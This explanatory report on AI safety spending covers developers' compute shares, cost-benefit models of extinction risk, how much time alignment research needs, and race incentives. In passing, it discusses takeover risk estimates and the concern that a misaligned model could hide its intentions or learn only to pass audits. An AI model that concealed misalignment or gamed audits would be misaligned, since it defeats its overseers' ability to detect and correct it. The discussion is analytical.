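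Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, safety's share of its computing power would have shrunk. Suppose the company had secured 100 units by July 2023 and then used 1,500 over the next four years. The team would have been entitled to 20 units, or 1.3% of the total. Arbel says the team received 1% to 2%, but how far OpenAI fell short depends on whether that is a percentage of its computing power in 2023 or of a later, larger amount.

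Three months after the pledge, and a week before the first international AI Safety Summit, leading researchers urged companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research and development funding on safety and ethical use (iTnews, *Governments, firms should spend more on AI safety, top researchers say*). The group included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of neural networks. Their paper, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, justified the share as comparable to spending on capabilities. That is an argument about priorities, and the researchers did not derive the number from the cost of solving particular problems or the harm that the spending might prevent.

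Anthropic's 6% is a share of computing power, so it can't be compared directly with the third that the researchers asked for. They meant a share of funding, which includes salaries, and they counted ethical use as well as safety. In the example of a company with 1,000 researchers, safety could take 20% of the payroll but only 6% of the computing power. That company would still miss the target, but its share of funding would be much closer to a third than 6% is.

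### How much more money the field could use

If funding rose suddenly, the field would soon run short of people to hire. EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale*, an online wiki, estimates that 2,000 to 3,500 people work full time on AI safety research worldwide, at a cost of $550 million to $1.3 billion a year. These rough figures imply an average of around $300,000 a person. If the field could train and supervise a quarter more researchers each year, it would gain 500 to 875 people and need about $150 million to $260 million more to employ them. Grants are expected to rise by about $1.2 billion between 2025 and 2026. Some of that will pay for policy work, campaigns and computing power, but if donors spent most of it on hiring, they would compete for the same people and drive up their pay.

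The supply may be less tight than this. The wiki counts another 2,000 to 5,000 machine learning researchers whose work is close to safety, and many may be willing to move into the field if someone funds them. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 that could be examined in full for the LessWrong post, only 150 had a link to a safety organisation or funder on its list, so researchers outside the established field already produce most of the growth. Existing organisations can expand too. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* describes one research non-profit's plan to enlarge its technical team with funding commitments it received during 2025.

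Funders also need people who can tell good projects from bad ones. According to the bulletin's figures, Coefficient Giving would distribute about $14 million per AI safety staff member in 2026, and the OpenAI Foundation $125 million. Small grants reach new people but take more work per dollar than large grants to established groups. Manifund, a platform on which individual experts choose many of the projects, made 234 grants totalling $6 million in 2025.

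Large developers are constrained more by chips and skilled staff than by cash. Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, so it could multiply its safety budget without raising new money. But it has also committed to around $800 billion of future computing costs, and in its draft prospectus it describes safety as competing with model development for chips and skilled staff. Moving good researchers from capability work to safety would ease the shortage of safety researchers immediately, whereas a grant to a university may take years to produce a trained researcher.

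Developers can increase spending on computing power much faster than on hiring, especially now that AI agents do a growing part of the research. A developer could give safety teams several times as many chips within months, and the higher share for safety in Anthropic's agent-directed research suggests that those teams can already use agents. Progress would then be limited by how many results people can check. If agents run ten times as many experiments with no increase in experienced reviewers, the reviewers must either ignore most of the results or trust other AI systems to judge them.

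## How much spending cost-benefit analysis supports

Governments often use cost-benefit analysis to decide how much to spend on preventing deaths, for example from road accidents or pollution, and economists have applied the same method to AI. It relies on the value of a statistical life, which is the amount governments assign to preventing one death, based on what people pay to avoid small risks of dying. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists estimate what people would pay from the extra wages workers demand for dangerous jobs, or from spending on smoke alarms and bicycle helmets. US agencies use values of around $10 million or more.

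*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses this figure to estimate what the United States should spend to lower the chance that AI kills everyone. The average estimate is slightly more than 8% of gross domestic product (GDP) a year, or about $2.5 trillion. The world now spends a few billion. Jones, an economist at Stanford, makes a reasonable argument for spending more than the world does now, but his model greatly overstates the amount because it compares ten years of benefits with one year of costs.

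### From the value of a life to a share of GDP

If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than the annual US GDP per person, which is about $85,000. Spread over twenty years, the $100,000 comes to $5,000 a year, or between 5% and 6% of GDP. Many AI researchers would consider a 1% risk low. In a survey of more than 2,500 of them, the median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded.

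Jones compares this with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by cutting back their economic activity to avoid it. Jones does not claim that 4% was the right amount. An earlier paper he co-wrote estimated that society would have given up 28% of GDP to avoid a disease that killed 0.44% of people.

Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York questioned the comparison with Covid at a 2025 conference. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari points out that Covid plainly killed people and the response had a well-defined cost, whereas the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what the money would pay for. Lashkari suggests climate change as another benchmark, on which the United States spends roughly 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP.

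Both of Jones's opening calculations also leave out how much of the risk the spending would remove. A person who would pay $100,000 to eliminate a 1% risk should pay nothing for a measure that leaves the risk at 1%.

### Jones's model

The model supplies the missing step. A typical person has income *y*, spends *x* of it on reducing the risk and consumes the rest. The person chooses *x* to make this sum as large as possible:

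*u*(*y* − *x*) + (1 − *d*(*x*))*bV*

The first term is the person's satisfaction, *u*, from consumption now. In the second term, *d*(*x*) is the chance of catastrophe after spending *x*, so 1 − *d*(*x*) is the chance of survival. *V* is the value of surviving, and *b* reduces that value slightly because it lies in the future.

Spending a little more lowers the first term at the rate *u′*(*y* − *x*), the satisfaction from the last dollar consumed. It raises the second term at the rate −*d′*(*x*)*bV*, which is the fall in risk multiplied by the value of surviving. At the best level of spending the two are equal:

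*u′*(*y* − *x*) = −*d′*(*x*)*bV*

People should keep spending on safety until the last dollar does as much good by lowering the risk as it would if spent on ordinary consumption.

Under this condition, the ratio of safety spending to consumption should equal the product of three numbers: the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1%, the risk itself, and the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. Jones uses values he considers low, assuming that 1% more spending cuts the risk by 0.01% of its level, that the risk is 1%, and that a person's remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption ($10 million divided by $56,000). Safety spending should then be 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%, of consumption.

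For the full results, Jones needed a formula for *d*(*x*). In his baseline the risk is 1%, money can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that half. After spending *n* years' worth of GDP, the remaining risk is therefore

0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5ⁿ

In the baseline, Jones assumes that spending one year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, spending a second year's GDP lowers it to 0.625%, and no amount of spending lowers it below 0.5%. Jones also assumes that the danger arrives after ten years and that people care only about their own lives. The table gives the best level of spending that Jones reports for the baseline and for cases that change one assumption at a time.

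| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk starts at 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk starts at 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
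| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The best budget can be smaller when spending is more effective. If spending a year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk, the best share to spend is lower than in the baseline, because less money is enough to remove most of that risk.

Since nobody knows the true values, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random. The starting risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the share of that risk that spending could remove ranged from none to all, and the value of a life ranged from $5 million to $15 million. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of runs and zero in 33%. With a starting risk of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and the share of runs in which the best level was zero fell to 13%.

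The zeros occur when the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. By Jones's approximation, the first dollar in the baseline buys about three dollars' worth, so making the removable share or the effectiveness of spending five times smaller is enough to produce a zero, as is a starting risk of 0.1%. A zero can therefore mean that AI is not very dangerous, or that it is dangerous and money cannot help. Someone who thinks alignment is impossible would set the removable share at zero and spend nothing on alignment, however high the risk.

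Running the model millions of times shows how the answer varies with the assumptions, but adds no evidence about which assumptions are true. The average answer is also not a recommended budget, because a government has to choose one amount before it knows which assumptions are true, and the best choice can differ from the average of the amounts that would be best if it knew.

### A decade of costs

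The results in the table conflict with the value of life that Jones starts from. In the baseline, a person with an income of $85,000 gives up 15.8% of it, about $13,400, every year for ten years, for a total of $134,000. In return, that person's risk of death falls from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000, or about a quarter of its cost.

Each period in the model lasts ten years. The discrepancy arises because the formula for the remaining risk includes all the spending in those ten years, while the equation includes only one year of the consumption people give up. Counting all ten years of lost consumption lowers the best level of spending to zero or almost zero in every row of the table except the last, where it falls from 29.5% to about 5%. By a rough estimate, fewer than a fifth of the random runs would then support any spending.

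The same correction applies to the 1.8%, which is a share of one year's consumption, or about $1,000 a person, but has to pay for the whole period. Over ten years that is $100 a person each year, or $34 billion a year for the 340 million people in the United States. This is far below the trillions in the simulations, but about six times a generous estimate of what the world spends on AI safety now.

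So the same paper can support spending nothing or $34 billion a year, depending on how much the first dollars reduce the risk. Jones set his baseline by guessing how much a year's GDP, about $31 trillion, would reduce it, and his formula makes the first billion dollars hardly more effective than the thousandth billion. The 1.8% calculation assumes that each 1% increase in spending lowers the risk by the same proportion, so the first billions reduce it much more than later ones. That seems closer to how research budgets work, since funders try to pay for the best projects first, but nobody has shown that it holds for extinction risk.

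A break-even test doesn't require choosing a formula. If each life is valued at $10 million, lowering the chance of extinction by 0.001 percentage points is worth $34 billion to Americans. In slides from August 2025, Jones called it "straightforward to justify" spending $100 billion, about a third of 1% of GDP. That spending would break even if it lowered the risk by 0.003 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.997%. At the effectiveness Jones assumes in his baseline, it would lower the risk by only about 0.001 percentage points.

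### What the money would achieve

Nobody has measured whether $100 billion of spending would lower the risk by 0.001 points, 0.003 points or a hundred times more, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Researchers can measure how often a safeguard stops an attack, as Anthropic did with its classifiers, but not how much the safeguard lowers the chance of an event that has never happened. Jones says his quick calculation is incomplete unless we know how effective the spending is.

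In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 kinds of risk would cause a catastrophe by 2030. They put the chance at 10% or more for 18 of the risks if organisations and governments carried on as usual, but above 10% for only five if "pragmatic mitigations" were in place.

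These answers suggest that experts expect ordinary measures to help a good deal. But the estimates cannot fill the gap in Jones's model, because they are not tied to a budget. The experts were also judging smaller disasters than Jones's model covers. A catastrophe in this study could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and the Covid pandemic passed both thresholds.

The starting risk is uncertain too. Lashkari notes that surveys of AI researchers suffer from known biases, including overconfidence and sensitivity to the wording of questions. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like Jones's assumes that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without examining whether it would have any incentive to. In *i think we will be ok*, the economist Joshua Gans similarly argues that if an AI would kill people only because they threatened its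 existence, it has little to fear from them while they find it so valuable. This argument doesn't address other reasons an AI might harm people, and Gans accepts that malicious people could misuse a weaker system first.

A government that distrusts all these numbers might plan for the worst plausible case instead of averaging over the possibilities, an alternative Lashkari raises. This would not necessarily raise spending. In the worst case the risk is high, which favours a larger budget, but spending does very little to reduce it, which favours a smaller one. Lashkari also notes that people in Jones's model decide only once, whereas information about the danger arrives over time. A government could therefore start with a modest programme, see which methods work and then expand it, as long as the evidence arrives before the danger.

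### What people would pay and what safety would cost

The value-of-life calculation gives the most that people would pay to reduce a risk, not the cost of reducing it. If $20 billion a year could fund every useful project, spending $300 billion would waste most of the money, however highly people value their lives. If the necessary safety work cost more than people would pay, they would be better off not building the dangerous system, assuming they could stop others from building it.

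Much of the cost of AI safety may fall outside research budgets. Gans argues that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI progress dramatically, and that nobody is doing so because AI is worth too much. If that is right, the main cost of safety is the benefit people forgo from AI. Gans overstates the case, since safety training and monitoring can lower some risks without a dramatic slowdown. But Lashkari argues more moderately that most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how AI develops, whereas Jones treats safety spending as a separate purchase that doesn't affect economic growth from AI.

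Jones's earlier work shows how much people could lose by going without AI. In a 2024 paper, he considered an AI that would raise economic growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone. People who are fairly averse to risk would accept no more than about a 2% chance of extinction in exchange for the growth alone. If the AI also halved the death rate by curing diseases such as cancer, even very cautious people would accept about a 25% chance of extinction. A full comparison therefore has to weigh the deaths a delay would cause against those it would prevent.

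*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models how a developer divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers during the 18 months in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts. In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early in the period, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. Customers lose services worth about two months of normal use. Taking the computing power from capability research instead would delay the finished AI. Whether customers would lose more that way depends largely on how much of the developer's computing power could serve them once the research is over.

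This trade-off is far more favorable than any in Jones's table, but it isn't evidence that safety research works that well. Gan describes the numbers as a scenario built from judgements about risk. The model is more useful for showing who bears the cost, and that the cost can take the form of lost services and delayed products even if no government spends any money.

What people say a life is worth can also differ from what they pay when everyone is at risk. Chevalier (2025) looked in *Existential AI risk* at defence against asteroids, which could also cause extinction. The United States has spent up to $3 billion on it since 2015, including on a mission that changed an asteroid's path in 2022. Chevalier guesses that this halved the risk, lowering the chance that an asteroid would wipe out the US population within ten years by about 1.2 in 100,000. Dividing the cost by the expected lives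 saved gives about $750,000 a life, a tenth of the comparable figure in Jones's model. At that value, Jones's baseline would support no spending even before the correction for time.

Chevalier's calculation assumes that another dollar would have bought as much protection as the average dollar did. If deflecting asteroids was just cheap, the low figure reflects that low price, and Americans might have paid much more if they had needed to. Public opinion fits that reading, since 60% of Americans in a 2023 survey thought asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority. Chevalier also suggests that voters may struggle to judge small probabilities. That problem would be worse for AI, because its risk can't be calculated from orbits as an asteroid's can.

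Concern for other people would justify more spending. Jones's baseline counts only the spender's own life, but a lower risk of extinction protects about eight billion people, and governments already pay to save strangers through foreign aid. An extension of the model uses aid budgets to infer how much consumption people will give up to save a stranger's life. Adding this modest altruism raises the 1.8% to 4%. With the same correction for time, that would be about $75 billion a year for the United States. The extension keeps Jones's assumption about how well the money works, so the case for spending is no more certain.

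### A case that does not depend on future generations

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley show that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports governments spending far more to reduce extinction risk than they do now. Some of the best-known arguments for such spending appeal instead to the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley think this is the wrong basis for government policy, because many voters do not share this concern and a government that took it to its conclusion would demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in risk.

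They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together, and count any event that kills at least 5 billion people. From published estimates, they put the average American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe within the next decade at about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They then work out whether a ten-year package of measures costing $400 billion would be worthwhile for the United States:

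1. The package lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.
2. A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's people, so each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 points. For 330 million people, that is 181,500 expected lives.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
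4. If the benefit comes only after ten years and the government discounts it at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

The benefit exceeds the cost, and Americans alive today would receive about $517 billion of that benefit. Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, including a 0.5-percentage-point reduction in risk, the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

The argument depends mostly on its first step. To support it, they ask readers to imagine many versions of the world that fit present evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That may well be right, but it is a judgement. It also makes each dollar more than 20 times as effective as in Jones's baseline, where $400 billion would lower the risk by only about 0.004 percentage points. This is why their package passes a test that Jones's baseline fails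 once the full cost is counted.

Their result supports AI spending less than the total suggests, because about $300 billion of the roughly $320 billion in costs they itemise is for preventing pandemics and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. They argue that the pandemic measures would be worthwhile even if those measures only prevented outbreaks as bad as Covid, so the whole package could pass a cost-benefit test even if the AI spending achieved nothing. On their most cautious figures, the AI part would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.0015 percentage points, or about 1 in 65,000. That is a small reduction to expect from $10 billion of research over ten years, and it is easier to defend than a claim about what spending a year's GDP would achieve.

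Shulman and Thornley think the same reasoning supports only limited spending. They expect returns to diminish steeply, partly because the best measures come first and partly because measures overlap. In one of their examples, a dangerous engineered disease has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and an early-warning system would halve the second. Either measure alone would reduce the total risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other would reduce it by only another quarter of a point. Overlapping AI safeguards would have diminishing returns for the same reason.

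What citizens are willing to pay also limits spending. A measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points would fail a cost-benefit test for the United States alone, though it could pass for a group of countries that shared the cost. Refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation would also fail, because they would save hardly anyone alive today. Shulman and Thornley think governments should build them only as far as citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future generations. An average of $5 per American would raise $1.65 billion a year, which they think is enough for extensive refuges.

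## How much time safety research would need

Even if a government funded all the safety research it wanted, the results would take time, and developers would probably keep improving their models in the meantime. Estimates of how long the research would take range from months to decades, and they are judgements by people who work on the problem rather than measurements.

### Why more money saves only some time

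Some safety work has to happen in order. In Anthropic's procedure for aligning the first human-expert-level systems, each round of audits and retraining builds on the one before. Extra staff could run more audits at once but could not start the next round until the current one had finished. If each round took six weeks, eight rounds would take almost a year.

New researchers take years to train, and experienced ones have to supervise them. Some experiments also need models that do not exist yet. Nobody can test a safety method on a system that outperforms human experts until someone builds one, and by then a rival may be close to building a stronger one.

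A simple formula shows what this does to a research budget:

progress = time × √researchers

Doubling the time spent on safety research doubles the progress, but doubling the staff adds only about 41%, because people duplicate one another's work, wait for one another's results and compete for the same supervisors. Suppose making advanced AI safe takes as much progress as 2,500 researchers, roughly the size of today's field, would make in ten years, and each researcher costs $300,000 a year.

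| Time allowed | Researchers needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2,500 | $7.5 billion |
| 5 years | 10,000 | $15 billion |
| 1 year | 250,000 | $75 billion |
| 3 months | 4 million | $300 billion |

Halving the time takes four times as many people and doubles the cost. Rich countries could afford every row of the table, since even the most expensive, at $300 billion, equals about 16 months of Amazon's planned capital spending. But they could not find enough researchers quickly, because if the field grew by a quarter each year, it would take about 20 years to reach the 250,000 that the one-year programme needs. That programme would therefore finish long after the ten-year one.

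The square root is only an illustration, and safety research may be easier to divide among researchers than the square root implies. If progress grew with the number of researchers to the power of 0.8, finishing in one year would take about 45,000 people. The field would still need 13 years to grow that large.

### How much time developers might have

The most important time for safety research may be the period that Gan modelled, when AI goes from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts. In the summer of 2026, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, wrote in *How to pace the US frontier* that its team's median estimates for the start of this period ranged from 2027 to 2030.

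The project's published forecasts for the length of the period, which Gan cites, have medians of 9 to 18 months. But they leave a 10% chance that it lasts longer than 3.6 years on the shortest forecast, or 15.5 years on the longest. If progress is that slow, safety researchers would have several years with advanced models without anyone having to slow development deliberately.

If AI progress is fast, the leading developer would have to slow down deliberately to make time for safety research, and could do so only until a rival caught up. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much Chinese progress comes from copying American models and methods. An international agreement could give researchers years or even decades.

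*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five plans, each needing less political will than the one before. In Plan A, strong international cooperation allows about ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years, and in Plan C, a leading company uses up its lead of two to nine months. Plan D leaves the work to a small team inside a company, with limited computing power. In Plan E, hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort. Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E.

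Time is not the only cause of that difference, since Plan A also assumes heavy spending and cooperative governments. Greenblatt still recommended concentrating on Plans C and D, because how likely each plan is matters as well as how safe it would be.

A few months of safety research might not be enough. The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises advice for a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months. The company should keep improving its models until they are just capable enough to take over safety research, then spend most of its lead making them trustworthy. A month of delay is more useful then because the models can do much of the work. Even so, the roadmap calls a takeover by misaligned AI "arguably the most likely outcome" of the plan.

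### The case for a decade

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommended a much longer delay. In its detailed scenario, the United States and China agree to slow down, so superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Greenblatt co-wrote *AI 2040* with five others, so its estimates are not independent of the ones above.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the text, describes the slowdown in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). From the early 2030s, both countries raise a shared limit on AI capability at the same rate. In the middle of the decade, they stop at systems about as capable as the best human experts and use enormous numbers of them to work on alignment. They build superintelligence only when they are confident they have solved alignment. The year 2040 is a guess about when that might be, and the countries could wait longer.

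The two countries could not wait forever, because the agreement would become harder to keep. Alexander points out that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The scenario also assumes that about 1.5% of existing chips escape the inspectors, and estimates that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to become dangerous. Hidden projects become easier as training gets cheaper. Alexander concludes that the two countries should plan to finish within a decade or two.

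The plan also calls for "total research transparency". Companies would have to publish how they design and train their models, while customers' conversations stayed private. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes this as the main way the two countries would decide what to regulate. Transparency could also save time, because academics and rival companies could check a developer's methods for flaws. This would put more skilled people on the problem without waiting for universities to train them.

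In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, explained why he thinks alignment is probably solvable but not within months. Researchers normally learn from failures, but a capable misaligned system might realise it was misaligned and hide this until nobody could stop it, so the worst failures might give no useful warning. Kokotajlo also expects developers to have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps to restart training with a different design. Each stop might be short, but together they would take longer than the few months a company could spare.

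Safer designs may also be slower. Kokotajlo imagines an alternative to written reasoning that passes complicated internal signals from one step to the next. It would be five times as efficient, but current alignment methods would not work on it. A developer that kept to readable text would face a large safety tax, partly in the form of delay.

Kokotajlo thinks even a decade would probably be too short if only people did the research, and hopes to get useful help from AI. With a couple of years and a huge investment, Kokotajlo expects researchers to learn how training produces traits such as honesty, and to build expert-level systems that really try to help. Nobody could guarantee that those systems would stay honest in every situation, but a billion of them, thinking 100 times as fast as people, might plausibly find a more reliable solution within a few years.

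Kokotajlo estimates that even if governments followed the plan, the chance of total catastrophe would be around 15%, about twice Greenblatt's figure for a decade of international cooperation. The scenario gives a 5% to 20% chance that governments will adopt anything like it.

### What critics would do with the time

The plan depends on first getting honest expert-level systems. Kokotajlo says that researchers at MIRI expect things to go wrong before then, because the people in charge will approve systems that only seem aligned. He responds to doubts about whether a decade is enough by saying that governments can extend the pause if the problem remains unsolved. That option helps if governments know the problem is unsolved, but MIRI's researchers worry that they will wrongly believe they have solved it.

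Other critics think the plan would speed up the wrong research. One reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that open publication has driven most scientific progress, including in AI, so publishing everything might help someone find a method efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware. The reader wanted legal limits on sharing new techniques. In reply, a defender of the plan pointed out that it already includes measures to slow progress in algorithms, and warned that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to assess the risks.

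The plan contains a conflict, because publications that let more people work on safety also let more people work on capability. Secrecy would slow both. Which it would slow more depends on how much safety researchers currently lose by not seeing what the companies do, and nobody has measured that.

Another commenter preferred restricting the supply of chips, and guessed that this alone might often gain 15 to 30 years. A third suspected that people could be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon. On that view, ten years is far too short, and people should use a longer delay to make themselves more intelligent before trying again. One of the scenario's authors replied that raising the whole population's intelligence would almost certainly take more than 30 years.

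The public also might not tolerate the wait. The scenario makes waiting attractive by assuming that AI at the level of human experts would make the economy grow by about 85% in a single year by 2032–33. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, finds the economic argument weak even for readers who accept the technological one. If growth were much slower, voters would gain less from waiting, and companies would have a stronger case for moving on to superintelligence.

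### What an extra year might buy

The AI Futures Project has also estimated what the United States could achieve alone. In its example, the period that begins with automated coding takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. To reduce that risk, the government requires each company to submit a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that its systems are safe enough for a stated use. Independent assessors estimate each company's risk, and the government sets a limit. The project thinks this could cut the total risk to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China.

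The project offers these numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about the speed of progress and the difficulty of alignment. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which models the race between developers, also treats the numbers as judgements and tests a lower pair, 25% and 10%.

The project says that a total risk of 40% across three frontier companies means an average of roughly 1% a month for each company. Those figures are consistent if the period lasts about 17 months. If the companies also used the extra year before China caught up, the period would last about 30 months, and a monthly risk of 1% would bring the total to about 60%. Keeping the total at 40% would require a monthly limit of about 0.6%. Delay therefore reduces the total risk only if the monthly risk falls enough to more than offset the extra months. The project concedes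 that its limit is enormously high. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) calculates how productive safety research would have to be for the estimate to be right. It treats the rules as a 12-month pause at the start of the period, during which researchers reduce the future hazard (the chance of catastrophe at each moment). To cut the total risk from 75% to 40%, they would have to remove 8.3% of the remaining hazard every month. After a year, 0.917¹², or about 35%, of that hazard would be left. The chance of avoiding catastrophe would then rise from 25% to 0.25^0.35, or about 61%.

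At the same rate, a two-year pause would cut the risk to just under 20%, and a three-year pause to about 10%. These figures assume that the first year works as well as the project hopes, because the monthly rate comes from the 40% estimate. They also assume that every month is equally productive, but research might slow down once the easier problems were solved, or speed up as AI assistants improved.

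### Aligning early systems without a breakthrough

The first dangerous systems might need much less time under Anthropic's procedure, which aims to catch and correct misalignment in those systems without first solving alignment in general. Developers would need only enough time to audit and retrain a model repeatedly until it appears well aligned. Leike reported that Anthropic's models improved during 2025, which suggests that this process can work quickly on today's failures.

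Kokotajlo's plan has a similar stage, in which researchers repeatedly change the training and study the result. The disagreement is about how many rounds researchers will need and whether they will know when to stop. A few months might be enough for an early system if audits reliably reveal misalignment. But if models can hide it, a company could finish on schedule with a misaligned system that had only learned to pass the audits. Even if this stage succeeds, the harder problem of aligning superintelligence would remain, and both approaches largely leave that to the AI systems.

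OpenAI's Superalignment team aimed to work out how to align superintelligence within four years, by July 2027. OpenAI disbanded the team long before then, which shows that a safety team can lose the time it planned on because its company changes priorities, even if no rival catches up. Because the team ended early, its experience can't show whether four years would have been enough.

### Whether AI researchers shorten the wait

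AI systems already do a substantial part of the research at leading companies. Anthropic estimated in 2026 that its Claude models led about a quarter of its research and development work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of software tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In November 2026 it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models.

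It is harder to say how much faster this makes AI progress as a whole. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but think its effect on capabilities is less clear. Many people inside the companies are worried enough to want a way to slow down. According to the Institute for Progress, a think tank, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers called on the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to control the pace of automated research through international coordination.

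AI researchers that think faster than people could help in a way that hiring cannot, because they would get through steps that have to happen in order more quickly. At 100 times human speed, a model could do in a month the thinking that would take a person more than eight years. Running more copies of a model is like hiring more staff, so by the square-root formula, doubling their number adds about 41% to research progress.

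Thinking is only part of research, however. Suppose a safety project would take people ten years, and AI speeds up nine of those years a hundredfold. The remaining year consists of training runs and of people checking results, which AI cannot speed up. The project then takes about 13 months. Making the AI ten times faster again would save only about one more month, because the training runs and checking would still take a year.

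Capability research may contain less work that resists automation. If only 2% of a ten-year capability project resisted it, the project would finish in under four months. Both projects would be far quicker, but safety, which originally took as long as capability, would now take more than three times as long. These figures are invented to illustrate how automation could make safety research much faster and still leave less time for it.

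There is some reason to expect a difference in this direction, since progress in capability is easier to score. Kokotajlo points out that developers can therefore collect plenty of data to train AI systems to do research. Some safety research can be scored too, for example by how often an attack succeeds, and AI should speed up that work in much the same way. But safety researchers have no such score for whether a model is hiding its intentions, or whether an argument about what people should want from AI is right. In a discussion of *AI 2040* on the Alignment Forum, one of its authors conceded that making AI systems competent enough at philosophy may be very difficult and may not happen by default.

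More capable models might not remove this limit. The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* predicts that human understanding will limit the pace of research once models can do most of it. Until people trust the models, they have to understand each result well enough to know it is correct, so a more intelligent model would often have to wait for them.

Safety accounts for a relatively large share of the computing power in Anthropic's agent-directed research, so there is no sign here that safety teams are slower to use AI agents. But the share does not show whether safety teams got results as quickly as capability teams did.

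If AI does speed up safety research, a month of delay late in AI development would allow more of that research than a month early on. The AI Futures Project accepts this, but gives several reasons not to leave the whole delay until then. Governments that slow development early would learn how to do it competently and set a precedent for doing it again. Governments that wait until AI has automated coding might change their minds about slowing down, or might not agree that developers have reached that milestone until they have passed more dangerous ones.

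## Why competing developers spend too little on safety

Developers spend too little on safety because most of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people, safety findings can help rivals, and being first to build advanced AI brings rewards.

An AI company would suffer much the same harm from a catastrophe whichever developer caused it. If three developers each account for a third of the danger, one that made its own systems perfectly safe would still face the other two thirds. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models an extreme case, in which a catastrophe would harm a company equally whether it or its rival deployed first. The harm then has no effect on the company's decision to deploy first, so the prospect of a larger catastrophe doesn't deter it. That conclusion is too strong for a company whose own caution would noticeably lower the risk it faces.

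A developer that publishes a safety method benefits somewhat, since a rival's disaster could hurt it too, but it has paid for research that gives it no competitive advantage. The method may even help rivals catch up. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?* (2025) notes that research that makes AI systems safer also makes them more reliable, which customers want. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) describes a similar problem between countries, in which a leading state may refuse to cooperate on safety because its rival could use the results to close the gap in capability.

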